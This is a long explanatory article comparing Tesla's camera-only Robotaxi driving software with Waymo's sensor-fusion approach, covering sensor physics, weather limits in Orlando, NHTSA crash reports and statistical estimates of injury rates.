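In a Tesla, nearly all the driving is done by one large neural network, a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In the conference talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) described a network that takes in video from all around the car and outputs the next steering and acceleration. Tesla trains it on recordings from customers' cars and searches those recordings for rare events to add to the training data.

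The network has to discard almost everything it receives. In Elluswamy's rough illustration, seven 5-megapixel cameras recording 30 seconds of video produce about two billion pieces of data, which the network must reduce to two. It also has to discard the right things. If branches sway in many clips where the driver brakes, the network could wrongly learn to brake for branches.

Elluswamy argued that this design can make judgments that are hard to write as rules. In one clip, a Tesla comes to a giant puddle. A strict rule against entering the oncoming lane would send it through the water, but the car has a long, clear view ahead and uses that lane to go around.

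Engineers cannot easily tell why a single network made a decision, so Tesla has the network produce extra outputs, including a 3D model of the scene and a description in words. If a car parks too close to another car, engineers can use these outputs to check whether it misjudged the distance. Each car also has two computers that check each other, and either can drive if the other fails. The second computer does not help if glare or rain spoils the camera images, because both computers rely on them.

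Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system with several parts. One combines camera, lidar and radar data to quickly locate the objects around the car. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside the road, this part can prompt the car to turn around even though the lane ahead is clear. A third uses the results from both to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path. Separate software checks the path before the car follows it.

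Waymo's cars use stored maps of the road. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), these maps help most in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and they let the computer use more of its processing power on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. The path checker checks that each planned path obeys traffic laws and is physically possible.

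Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* found that Tesla's supporters often greatly exaggerate the difference by describing Tesla's system as modern AI and Waymo's as handwritten rules. Like Tesla, Waymo trains its system "end to end", meaning an error in the final driving decision leads to corrections in every part of the network. Without the part that combines data from the sensors, Waymo's design would look much like Tesla's.

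Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the newsletter that a single undivided network was "wildly inadequate" for safe full autonomy at scale. Tesla began unsupervised rides in Austin the following month and has since driven millions of miles that way, so such a network can at least run a growing taxi service. Judging whether it does so safely enough requires the crash records.

### Measuring 60 meters

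A car traveling at 45 mph takes three seconds to reach a person standing in the road 60 meters (about 200 feet) ahead.

A lidar pulse takes 400 billionths of a second to reach an object 60 meters away and return. The sensor multiplies that time by the speed of light, 300,000 kilometers a second, and halves the result to get the distance. If its clock is off by one billionth of a second, the distance is off by 15 centimeters. The calculation is the same for a person, a mattress or an object that the software has never encountered.

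A camera records only the direction and brightness of the light, so the software has to infer the distance, partly from how large an object appears. With a plausible lens for a 5-megapixel camera, a person 1.7 meters tall would be about 57 pixels high at 60 meters, and so would a person 1.5 meters tall at 53 meters. An error of 20 centimeters in the estimated height therefore causes an error of 7 meters in the distance, or about a third of a second of driving.

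Motion gives a better clue to distance. After one second the car is 40 meters from the person, whose image is now one and a half times as tall. If an image grows by a factor of *k* while the car covers a distance *d*, the remaining distance to a stationary object is *d*/(*k* − 1). Here that is 20/0.5, or 40 meters, and the calculation does not require the person's height.

The formula gives the wrong distance if the object is moving too. Suppose the car is following a cyclist who is riding at 5 meters a second. As the gap shrinks from 60 meters to 45, the image grows by a third, and the formula gives a distance of 60 meters instead of 45. But the growth still gives the correct time to impact, three seconds, which is what the car needs to know to brake in time. Software can often drive well from video without knowing exact distances, and this is a good reason to take Tesla's approach seriously.

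Cameras need time to judge distance from motion, whereas lidar measures it with a single pulse. In a tenth of a second, the person's image grows by only about 2 pixels, and a blurred edge or a raindrop can hide that change.

The network can learn such clues in training, without Tesla's engineers writing these formulas into the car. It can also combine them with other clues, such as where an object touches the road. Elluswamy showed detailed 3D scenes that Tesla's software had built from camera views alone. The scenes are evidence that the method can work well, though Tesla chose which ones to show.

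Lidar cannot tell a red light from a green one, and rain or spray can scatter its pulses. Waymo (2026) wrote that upgrades to its newest lidar help it penetrate heavy freeway spray and avoid distortion near highly reflective signs, which suggests earlier versions had trouble with both. Radar measures speed directly and works through rain and fog, but generally gives a coarser picture.

Academic tests also favor lidar for locating objects, though cameras have narrowed the gap. Researchers often use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore. They score each program out of 100 on how well it finds objects and estimates their position, size, direction and speed. In 2022, the camera-only program BEVFormer scored 56.9, while BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar, scored 72.9. A year later the camera-only StreamPETR reached 67.6, but the combined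 systems were improving too.

These scores are weak evidence of how a Robotaxi will drive. The nuScenes collection contains less than six hours of driving, a tiny fraction of what Tesla can collect from its customers. People marked the correct answers using lidar data, which may favor programs that use lidar. A program can also lose points for placing a distant parked car a meter too far away, an error that would not change how a taxi drives.

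### The argument over extra sensors

Tesla's best-known argument is that if a person can drive with their eyes, a car should be able to as well, as local technology and theme park commentator Tharin White summarized it for FOX 35. The comparison is sound in good conditions, where the images contain enough information for safe driving. Cameras also have an advantage over a human driver because they cover every direction at once and the computer never gets distracted.

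The comparison with human drivers is weaker in bad conditions, because people also drive badly in heavy rain and glare. A driver can lower the visor, lean to one side or wipe a misted window, but a fixed camera can't do any of this unless the manufacturer provides a substitute. Waymo also wants its cars to drive better than human eyesight allows, which is a reason to add sensors even if people manage without them.

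Cost is another argument for using cameras alone. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Kurek's abstract for a company talk in December 2025, attributes Tesla's choice of sensors to tight limits on power and cost. kvynlim, a personal compilation of notes on self-driving technology, puts a camera at $10 to $20 and a high-end automotive lidar at $500 to more than $10,000. These figures are rough, but high-end lidar does cost far more than a camera.

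The added cost of lidar matters less for a taxi than for a private car. Waymo's newest system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Waymo (2024), down from the 29 cameras and five lidars that Electrek reported on its Jaguars. At kvynlim's prices, four lidars would cost $2,000 to $40,000. A taxi that drives 200 miles a day for five years covers 365,000 miles, so the lidars would add between half a cent and 11 cents a mile. Tesla charged roughly $1 a mile in Orlando at launch. At a similar fare, Waymo could easily cover half a cent a mile, but 11 cents would be a significant expense.

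The taxi figures understate Tesla's cost argument, because the company also plans to let customers' cars join the fleet. Few buyers would pay thousands of dollars for sensors they might never need, and Tesla has already sold millions of cars without them.

Musk also argues that extra sensors can confuse a car. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the software has to choose between them. Relying too much on the radar makes the car brake unnecessarily, while relying too much on the camera makes the radar useless. This was a serious problem when engineers had to write the rules for settling such conflicts. Waymo now trains one network on all the sensors together, so it can learn which to rely on in which conditions. A disagreement can also be a useful sign that the car should slow down.

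Waymo's central reply is that different sensors fail in different conditions. Suppose cameras miss one hazard in 10,000 and lidar misses one in 1,000. If the failures were unrelated, both would miss only one hazard in 10 million. In practice, some conditions impair both. If lidar also missed half of the hazards that the cameras missed, the combined miss rate would be one in 20,000, only half the rate for cameras alone. The value of lidar therefore depends on how often it detects hazards that the cameras miss, and neither company has published that figure.

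### Rain, low sun and darkness in Orlando

Orlando is a demanding place to test whether cameras alone are enough, because Tesla launched in July and thunderstorms are common there on summer afternoons. The table shows how the main local conditions affect each sensor.

| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens and water in the air hide detail | Rain and spray scatter some pulses | Works well |
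| Low sun | Glare can wash out part of the image | Mostly works well | Works well |
| Night | Depend on headlights and streetlights | Supplies its own light | Works well |
| Flooded road | Show the surface but not the depth | Cannot reliably measure the depth | Cannot measure the depth |

Critics focus on the first two rows. CleanTechnica (2026) argued in March that heavy rain and bright, low sun "disastrously" compromise Tesla's cameras, and speculated that this might be holding back the rollout. Federal regulators had raised similar concerns in May 2025, when NHTSA asked Tesla how its cars would handle glare, fog, dust, rain and snow, InsideEVs reported.

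Glare from low sun is a predictable problem in the Orlando zone. Lee Vista Boulevard, one of its main roads, runs roughly east to west, so a car there can face almost directly into the rising or setting sun. Lidar would still detect a pedestrian hidden by the glare, but it could not read a traffic light in the same direction, so Waymo's cars need good cameras too.

Night driving has mattered more since November 12, when Tesla moved Orlando to 24-hour service. Elluswamy described a case from Tesla's testing in which a car passed too close to a person walking a dog at night and the human driver stepped in. Tesla recreated the scene in a simulator, where newer software gave the pedestrian more room. The example shows that Tesla can correct a mistake without new sensors, but a driver had to catch the mistake on the road, and an unsupervised Robotaxi in Orlando has nobody to do that.

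Tesla has made some changes to keep the cameras clear. On May 23, two months before the launch, an enthusiast account on X posted footage of about 18 Model Ys at a Tesla service center in Clermont, about 25 miles west of downtown Orlando. *Tesla Robotaxi Model Ys Spotted in Florida with New Hardware* (2026), an article from the Tesla accessory seller Basenor, reports that several had washers for the rear camera, which Tesla fits only to Robotaxi vehicles.

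A private owner can wipe a dirty lens, but a driverless taxi may work for hours before an employee inspects it. Not Tesla App's *Tesla's New Camera Cleaning Feature and the Future of Cleaning Robotaxis* explained that a dirty side camera could prevent a safe lane change and a blocked rear camera could make reversing nearly impossible. Tesla's washers address this by removing mud and drops from the lens, but they do nothing about glare or heavy rain between the camera and the road. Waymo also fits cleaning systems, and relies on lidar and radar when cleaning is not enough.

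### Whether the service stops in storms

Tesla's rules do not allow its Robotaxis to drive in the worst of Orlando's weather. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), written for police and fire crews, allows driving by day and night in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. It excludes heavy rain, flooding and hurricane-strength winds, among other conditions. The service takes no new rides when Tesla expects extreme weather. A car caught in an unexpected storm should park at the nearest safe place, where Tesla's staff can then recover the car and its passengers.

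Tesla wrote those limits before it had any service in Florida. It issued a new edition of the *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) in April, so the rules for Orlando may differ. If the limits still apply, they could interrupt the service often. The plan does not define heavy rain, but US forecasters use the term for more than 0.3 inches an hour, and a summer storm in Orlando can easily exceed that. Most of these storms pass quickly, so a typical interruption might last an hour rather than a day.

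In the summer of 2025, Tesla's support staff called two passengers during a ride in Austin and asked them to get out because bad weather was coming, Futurism reported. The app listed high demand as the reason, and the passengers were able to book another car moments later. Tesla was willing to stop a ride for weather, but it did so clumsily and perhaps too early.

Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Navigates Flooded Streets Autonomously in Miami* describes a clip of a Robotaxi driving through standing water in July 2026. Basenor presents this as an achievement, but it conflicts with the 2025 plan, which excludes flooding. Tesla may have relaxed the limit, or the car may have failed to recognize how deep the water could be. No local report seems to have recorded what the Orlando cars do in a storm. Most likely, Tesla stops or delays rides in the heaviest rain but doesn't always manage to keep its cars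 out of it.

Waymo's cars use lidar and still have the same problem. Waymo's *Rain Testing in the Sunshine State* (2019) announced heavy-rain tests in Florida more than six years before the company opened in Orlando. Yet in May 2026 Waymo halted service in five cities because of flood risk (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*), including Dallas, Austin, Houston and San Antonio (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas*). On November 23 it paused service in San Francisco ahead of rain and unusually high tides, after cars had stalled in heavy rain the week before (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides*, 2026).

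These pauses weaken the simplest argument for lidar. More sensors should help a car detect a pedestrian through rain, but they do not let it determine whether a flooded street is 3 inches or 2 feet deep. The pauses also do not show that the two systems are equally good in rain, because a company can stop early out of caution. A fair comparison would need the hours each service lost to weather in the same city and its crashes while driving in rain.

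### "A general solution that works anywhere"

Tesla's best evidence for Musk's claim comes from customers' cars. Elluswamy said that the first software Tesla released in China had trained on "literally zero China data", and he showed clips of it handling narrow mountain roads and dense fog. Tesla had also begun releasing the software in Europe, and about 1.3 million cars worldwide had it. Tesla chose the clips, but software that could drive only in familiar cities would not have managed the driving they show.

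But those cars had a driver ready to take over, which makes the test much easier. If software needs one correction every 5,000 miles, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would step in two or three times and would probably be impressed. A fleet driving 153,000 miles a day, roughly Tesla's recent average, would need about 30 corrections a day, with nobody in the driver's seat to make them. So software that works almost anywhere with supervision may be ready for only a few places without it.

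Tesla's executives gave other reasons for opening one city at a time. Moravy cited differing local rules, but that explanation fits Nevada better than Florida or Texas, where state law largely prevents cities from setting their own rules for driverless cars. Differing local rules also do not explain why the service covers Lee Vista Boulevard but not downtown Orlando.

Taneja, the finance chief, was more candid, saying that Tesla was working through "different kinks" in both software and operations and wanted to solve them with a small fleet before deploying many cars, CTV News reported. If some of those kinks are in the software, it does not yet work equally well everywhere. Basenor reported in May that a larger expansion depended partly on version 15 of FSD, which Tesla expected around the end of the year.

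Tesla also began on quieter streets in Miami and Houston, where CTV News described its zones as less-trafficked neighborhoods outside the city centers. That pattern suggests caution about busy streets, but it does not prove that the software cannot handle them. Tesla may have lacked places to park and charge the cars, or wanted more testing on particular roads. Elluswamy said a system could drive safely for a year and then have one failure that ended the program, which is a good reason for caution even if the software is general.

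Waymo's approach is also less tied to individual cities than Musk has suggested. It uses detailed maps to speed up testing in a new city, and Understanding AI judged its software capable of adapting to new places. Tesla avoids the work of building those maps, which is an advantage if it wants to cover the whole country. But Tesla still had cars in the Orlando area at least 59 days before the first public ride there.

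Musk's claim is largely right about supervised driving but still premature for unsupervised rides, which Tesla offers only in parts of eight metro areas. The next expansion in Orlando could help explain why the service is so limited. If Tesla opens downtown with essentially its current software, the obstacle was probably testing or operations, but if it has to wait for version 15, the software was probably part of the problem.

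## Whether the cars are safe without a person on board

Public data is not yet enough to show whether Tesla's Robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. By the end of September 2026, Tesla had reported 24 crashes in about 2 million miles of driving with no employee in the car. One involved a reported injury. This evidence doesn't establish either Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" or critics' estimate that the cars crash four times as often as human drivers.

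### What Tesla has to report

Since 2021, NHTSA, the federal regulator, has required companies that make or operate automated cars to report crashes. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect six days before the first Robotaxi ride in Austin. Tesla must report a crash if its automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before impact through the end of the crash. This applies regardless of fault, so a crash can count even if another driver hits a Robotaxi from behind at a red light.

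Tesla has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to the hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing. It must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. It must still report smaller amounts of damage if the Robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

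The crash-reporting rules for owners' cars are looser. When a person supervises FSD, Tesla has to report only the more serious crashes, and it may never hear about some of them.

NHTSA's guide to its crash data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that early reports can be incomplete or wrong because companies must file them before verifying what happened. NHTSA also does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so anyone calculating a crash rate for Robotaxi has to rely on the mileage Tesla announces.

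A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. For most of Robotaxi's first year, Tesla withheld the written accounts as confidential business information, so the public could see what a car had hit but not how the crash happened. In May 2026, Tesla released accounts of all 17 crashes it had reported by then, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026).

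Records for privately owned Teslas are still less open. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports redacted federal records as late as November.

### 43 crashes

Greenberg's July article in Orlando Weekly gave a total of 17 incident reports for Austin. That number was two months old, since it matches the May total.

In the latest count, Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, used NHTSA data to list 43 Robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026.

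| Reported crashes | Monitor aboard | No monitor aboard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reported injury | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Injury without hospital treatment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Injury with hospital treatment | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 43 |

The most serious category can include mild cases. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarizes a September report from Dallas, probably of the one driverless injury in the table. The car drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph with two riders inside, and one later said they had sought medical care. NHTSA's data lists this as a minor injury with hospitalization. Tesla had to report it even if it had not confirmed the rider's account.

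The first crashes without a monitor on board happened in May, although Tesla had been running such rides since January. There were three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. In July, Tesla told investors that its first 380,000 unsupervised miles had brought "zero notable incidents", but by then its cars had been in about eight reportable crashes without a monitor. The claim could still be true if "notable" means an injury or serious damage, but investors could easily have taken it to mean that there had been no crashes.

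Tesla's figures don't support the claim that the cars became more crash-prone as the fleet grew. Motorhead argued that crashes were rising faster than miles, which was true in August, when crashes tripled from the month before and mileage roughly doubled. But Tesla's announced totals suggest that the cars drove about 470,000 miles in August and a little over a million in September, so the crash rate fell from one every 52,000 miles to one every 178,000. Late reports could still add to September's six crashes, which are too few to establish a trend.

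The count of 43 may not include every Cybercab crash. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight in the car's first two months of service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of these happened while the cars were operating as driverless taxis, at no more than about 5 mph. Two others caused injuries, but these happened in high-speed tests with a test driver aboard.

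Those two injury crashes are probably missing from Motorhead's tally, which lists only two injury crashes with an employee in the car. Electrek mentioned "a couple of injuries" in July, before the Cybercab carried its first paying passenger. The high-speed tests matter little to Orlando's riders, who get the Model Y.

### When a person drives from a distance

When a Robotaxi has no monitor on board, a person can still drive it remotely for part of a trip. If the software gets stuck, a Tesla employee called a teleoperator can take over the steering, brakes and accelerator.

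In July 2025, a Robotaxi in Austin stopped on a street and could not get moving. The monitor on board asked for help, and a teleoperator took control, sped up, turned left, drove over the curb and hit a metal fence. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that a teleoperator was also driving in a crash in January 2026. Both cars had a monitor on board but no passengers.

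Motorhead found five such crashes by the end of September, three of them after Tesla began unsupervised rides. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the teleoperator took over. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have filed since 2021 described a person driving remotely at the time.

Motorhead objected that Tesla had reported all five crashes with its automated system "verified engaged". This may be less misleading than it sounds, because NHTSA counts a system as engaged if it was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash. If the software was driving 20 seconds before a teleoperator hit a fence, Tesla should mark it as engaged. Tesla also left the teleoperator out of the driver field in two of the reports, which is harder to defend.

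These crashes are weak evidence of how well the software drives, but they count against the service because a rider in Orlando faces the same danger whether the software or a remote employee steers into a fence. They also show that Tesla cannot make the cars safe just by having an employee take over whenever the software is stuck, since the employee sees the street through cameras and cannot feel how the car is moving.

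### Incidents in Tampa and Orlando

Within a day of the launch, someone in Tampa saw a Robotaxi driving the wrong way down a one-way street, according to Greenberg. No other outlet seems to have covered it, and Greenberg mentioned no collision. If the car hit nothing, Tesla did not have to report the incident to NHTSA, so the federal data can miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash.

Waymo has had a similar failure in the same city. *University of Tampa students recall a Waymo ride gone wrong* (Brisk, 2026) describes a Waymo that drove into oncoming traffic after a Buccaneers football game.

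A Robotaxi can also cause damage without putting anyone in much danger. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) reported in August that a car surrounded by bollards had forced its way out. If a bollard broke, Tesla would have to report it, even if it was cheap, because the Robotaxi was the only vehicle involved.

No news outlet appears to have reported a Robotaxi crash in Orlando since the launch, but this is weak evidence that the cars there are especially safe. If Orlando had about six cars, each driving 200 miles a day, they would have covered some 160,000 miles by early December. At the national average of one crash per 83,000 miles, they would have had about two crashes, and a minor crash would probably not make the news.

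### The federal probe of nine collisions

Greenberg also wrote that NHTSA had begun a probe in the spring after linking "Tesla Robotaxi technology" to nine collisions, one of them fatal. Those collisions involved FSD in customers' cars, not Robotaxis.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) dates the start of the investigation to October 2024, eight months before the first Robotaxi ride. The agency studied the software that owners must supervise. The fatal crash took place on November 28, 2023. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, which is probably what Greenberg meant by a probe launched in the spring. NHTSA must complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The agency was also checking whether six more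 crashes were related.

The investigation concerns how FSD handles degraded camera visibility. The software is supposed to detect when glare, dust or something else in the air has degraded the cameras' view, and then warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect common conditions of this kind, or warned the driver only just before impact. In the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

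Tesla began work on an improved detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have changed the outcome in three of the nine cases. NHTSA thinks there may have been more crashes, because limits in Tesla's data made it hard to identify them all.

The investigation matters for the taxis because they also rely on cameras and run a version of the same software. TTNews described it as adding to scrutiny of the technology behind Tesla's robotaxi plans. A late warning is a problem even in a private car, but in an unsupervised Robotaxi nobody is in a position to act on it, so the car has to detect the loss of visibility and slow down or stop by itself.

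Still, the nine crashes are not evidence that Robotaxis have the same fault. Tesla says its new way of processing the raw camera signal eliminates the glare problem, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. The Robotaxi software may be newer than the software in the cars that crashed, and Tesla keeps its taxis off the road in some bad weather. NHTSA tests of the Robotaxi software in low sun and dust would be the best evidence, but the agency has not published any.

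NHTSA has other investigations that readers could confuse with this one. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) lists a separate case covering 2.88 million cars with FSD, based on more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. It also covers the death of a 76-year-old woman in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, when a Model 3 hit her home. The driver said an automated driving assistance system was engaged. Elluswamy replied that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, reaching 73 mph. In an owner's car, investigators have to work out how much the driver contributed, which makes such crashes a poor guide to how a Robotaxi would behave. (NHTSA's query about the Cybercab, opened in September, concerns how Tesla certified the car, not a crash.)

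### "Roughly four times" the human rate

At the time of the Orlando launch, Electrek wrote that, according to community tracking, the incident rate in Austin was roughly four times that of human drivers. That estimate was five months old. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) gave the calculation in February as 14 crashes in about 800,000 paid miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Electrek had estimated the mileage from an earlier figure of 700,000 because Tesla had not published one for that date.

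According to Fortune (2026), the comparison used Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers, and Tesla looked worse against NHTSA's. A ratio of four implies that people crash about once every 230,000 miles. TechSpot gave a national average of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or about one per 200,000 including unreported crashes. Using the police-reported average as the benchmark would more than double the ratio.

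| Robotaxi crashes | Miles per crash | Compared with one per 200,000 | Compared with one per 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To mid-January, paid miles only | 57,000 | 3.5 times | 8.8 times |
| To mid-January, if 40% of driving was empty | 95,000 | 2.1 times | 5.3 times |
| No monitor, to the end of September | 83,000 | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| No monitor, September only | 178,000 | 1.1 times | 2.8 times |

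The January estimate divides all crashes by paid miles only. But Tesla also has to report crashes on the way to a pickup, and at least two of the 14 happened with no passenger aboard. If 40% of the miles were driven without a passenger, which is only an assumption, the total distance was about 1.3 million miles and the ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.1.

The Robotaxi and human crash figures also include different kinds of crashes. Tesla has to report a bump at walking pace if it damages something, and its cars record nearly everything that happens to them. A person who scrapes a pole in a parking lot usually drives away without reporting it. The allowance for unreported human crashes corrects some of this, but nobody knows how many such scrapes people have. Human drivers also cover many of their miles on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, while Robotaxis work mainly on city streets.

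Other differences favor Tesla. Its cars avoid the worst weather, and for most of the period the January estimate covers, they had monitors who could prevent crashes, so the software alone might have done worse.

This method is not a sound basis for judging Tesla, because it makes Waymo, which has a good safety record, look twice as crash-prone as human drivers. Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 reports between them, and Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026. That is about one report per 100,000 miles, twice the adjusted benchmark for people. Yet WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026) covered a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that reached the opposite conclusion. Waymo's real rate is lower than the reports suggest, because they include Zoox, test drives and minor crashes from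 before the $1,000 threshold.

The "four times" figure was a fair reading of the numbers available in February, using one benchmark. It is poor evidence about unsupervised rides in Orlando because it covers cars in another city, mostly with human monitors, and counts trivial contacts together with serious crashes. A better comparison would use injury crashes on city streets.

### How much 2 million miles can prove

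Injury crashes are rare, so a small fleet can go a long time without one even if its cars are dangerous. If a fleet averages *r* injury crashes per mile, the chance that it has none in *N* miles is *e*^(−*rN*), which falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. After *N* miles without an injury crash, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*N*.

The limit is 7.9 injury crashes per million miles for the 380,000 miles Tesla announced in July, and it would be 1.5 per million for 2 million miles.

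TechSpot's national figure for human drivers works out to two police-reported crashes per million miles. Roughly a quarter of such crashes in the United States injure someone, so the human rate is about 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. Tesla's first 380,000 miles were injury-free, but that is too few miles to rule out a rate 16 times as high. Tesla would need about 6 million injury-free miles to show that its cars were no worse than the average driver. The human rate on city streets is probably higher than 0.5, which would somewhat reduce the number of miles needed.

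The unsupervised cars had one injury crash in 2 million miles, so the 3/*N* formula, which assumes no injuries, doesn't apply to the full distance. The upper limit rises to about 4.7/*N*, or 2.4 injury crashes per million miles. The best single estimate is one per 2 million miles, the same as the human average, but the record is also consistent with a rate nearly five times that average or one-twentieth of it.

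A single disputed case therefore changes the upper limit considerably. If a human driver hit a pothole and a passenger felt hurt, police statistics would probably not include it. Without the Dallas case, the upper limit drops back to 1.5, still three times the human rate, while one more injury would raise it to about 3.1.

Tesla's December total of 10 million miles could narrow this range considerably. Over that distance, human drivers would have about five injury crashes. Tesla could show that its cars did better only if they had no more than one, and they probably already had one in Dallas. The comparison also requires all 10 million miles to have been unsupervised, which is uncertain. Motorhead's count ends in September, so it covers only about a fifth of the distance.

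With more miles, the cars could have more injury crashes and still be shown to be safer than human drivers. If they have 0.25 injury crashes per million miles, half the human rate, they would have about six in 24 million miles, and the upper limit on their rate would fall just below the human rate. At its recent average of 153,000 miles a day, Tesla would go from 10 million miles to 24 million in about three months. By spring 2027, outsiders may be able to judge whether Robotaxis as a whole injure fewer people than human drivers do.

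Judging the safety of the Orlando fleet alone will take much longer. Six cars each driving 200 miles a day would need more than 13 years to cover even 6 million miles. Deaths are also much rarer than injuries. With human drivers, the United States has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles, so Tesla would need well over 200 million miles without a death to show that it matched them.

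### Waymo's longer record

Waymo has driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's November article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Even at 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 135 over that distance, and a fleet with an 82% lower rate would have had about 24, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

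Waymo did the analysis itself, so its result calls for some caution. It had to choose which human drivers to compare its cars with, and overestimating their crash rate would make the cars look safer than they are. The Insurance Institute, an outside body, also found a large advantage in its study, which makes this less of a worry. Its 68% refers to reported crashes, not injury crashes, so the two percentages do not conflict.

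Waymo's result shows that a driverless taxi can be much safer than a human driver, and it gives Tesla a standard to meet. It does not apply to Tesla's cars, because Waymo's have different sensors and software, and Waymo built up its mileage over many more years. Tesla's record is still too short to show whether its cars are as safe as Waymo's or several times more dangerous.

Waymo's cars still make serious mistakes. On November 11, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, but it stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, while continuing its city service. By the end of the month, it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two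 Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

The freeway incidents did not raise Waymo's crash rate, and the wrong-way Tesla in Tampa probably did not raise Tesla's. In the freeway incidents, several cars made the same mistake. A fault in shared software can appear in every car that meets the same situation, whereas one bad human driver endangers the people nearby. A good average over 270 million miles does not rule out such a fault, and neither would 10 million good miles from Tesla, especially after a major software update.

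## What keeps the fleet small

Tesla probably kept its Orlando fleet small because it did not yet trust its software to drive hundreds of cars with nobody inside. Practical work such as charging the cars and rescuing stuck ones may also have slowed the fleet's growth. Florida law and a shortage of vehicles explain very little.

Executives and analysts have offered four explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of growth.

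| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Validation | Fleets grow as safe miles build up or better software arrives, whatever the state |
| Local rules | Fleets stay small where rules are strict and grow where they are loose |
| Operations | Fleets grow as Tesla opens depots and hires staff, and fastest near its existing sites |
| Vehicles | Fleets grow when the factory delivers more cars |

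### "Rigorous validation"

On the April 22 earnings call, Musk said that "the limiting factor for expansion is really rigorous validation", according to Alvarez's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026). Validation is the testing a company uses to decide whether its software is safe enough to release. Musk did not want a single accident or injury as the service grew, and said there had been none so far. That could be true only of the unsupervised rides, because the service as a whole had reported 14 crashes by mid-January.

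A year earlier, Musk had been confident that millions of Teslas would be driving themselves in the second half of 2026. Now he told investors that it made no sense to deploy the technology widely before a coming software update that would make it safer, as Reuters' *Musk sounds cautious tone on robotaxis amid slower-than-expected rollout* reported. Seth Goldstein, an analyst at Morningstar, thought this was sensible caution from a company that could not afford an incident. A post on the Motley Fool's investor forum, *Tesla Q1 Earnings*, took the same remarks as an admission that the software still needed major improvements. (The post also wrote that version 15 of FSD would need a new onboard computer. Musk had said that it would run on AI4, the computer in Tesla's current cars.)

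Both sides accept that Tesla was not ready to run a large driverless fleet in April, but they disagree about why. If Tesla lacked only evidence that its cars were safe, it could have kept the same software and added cars as it collected more safe miles. If the cars did not yet drive well enough, Tesla had to wait for better software, because more miles on the same version would not have helped.

Musk's remarks support the critics' view here, because a company waiting only for test results would have no reason to wait for the next update. In July, Elluswamy also tied future growth to new software. Tesla had planned about seven major sets of improvements for version 15, and the Robotaxi fleet was already running early builds with 40% of them, according to AllMind. Elluswamy expected the rest to help sustain the growth rate through the end of the year.

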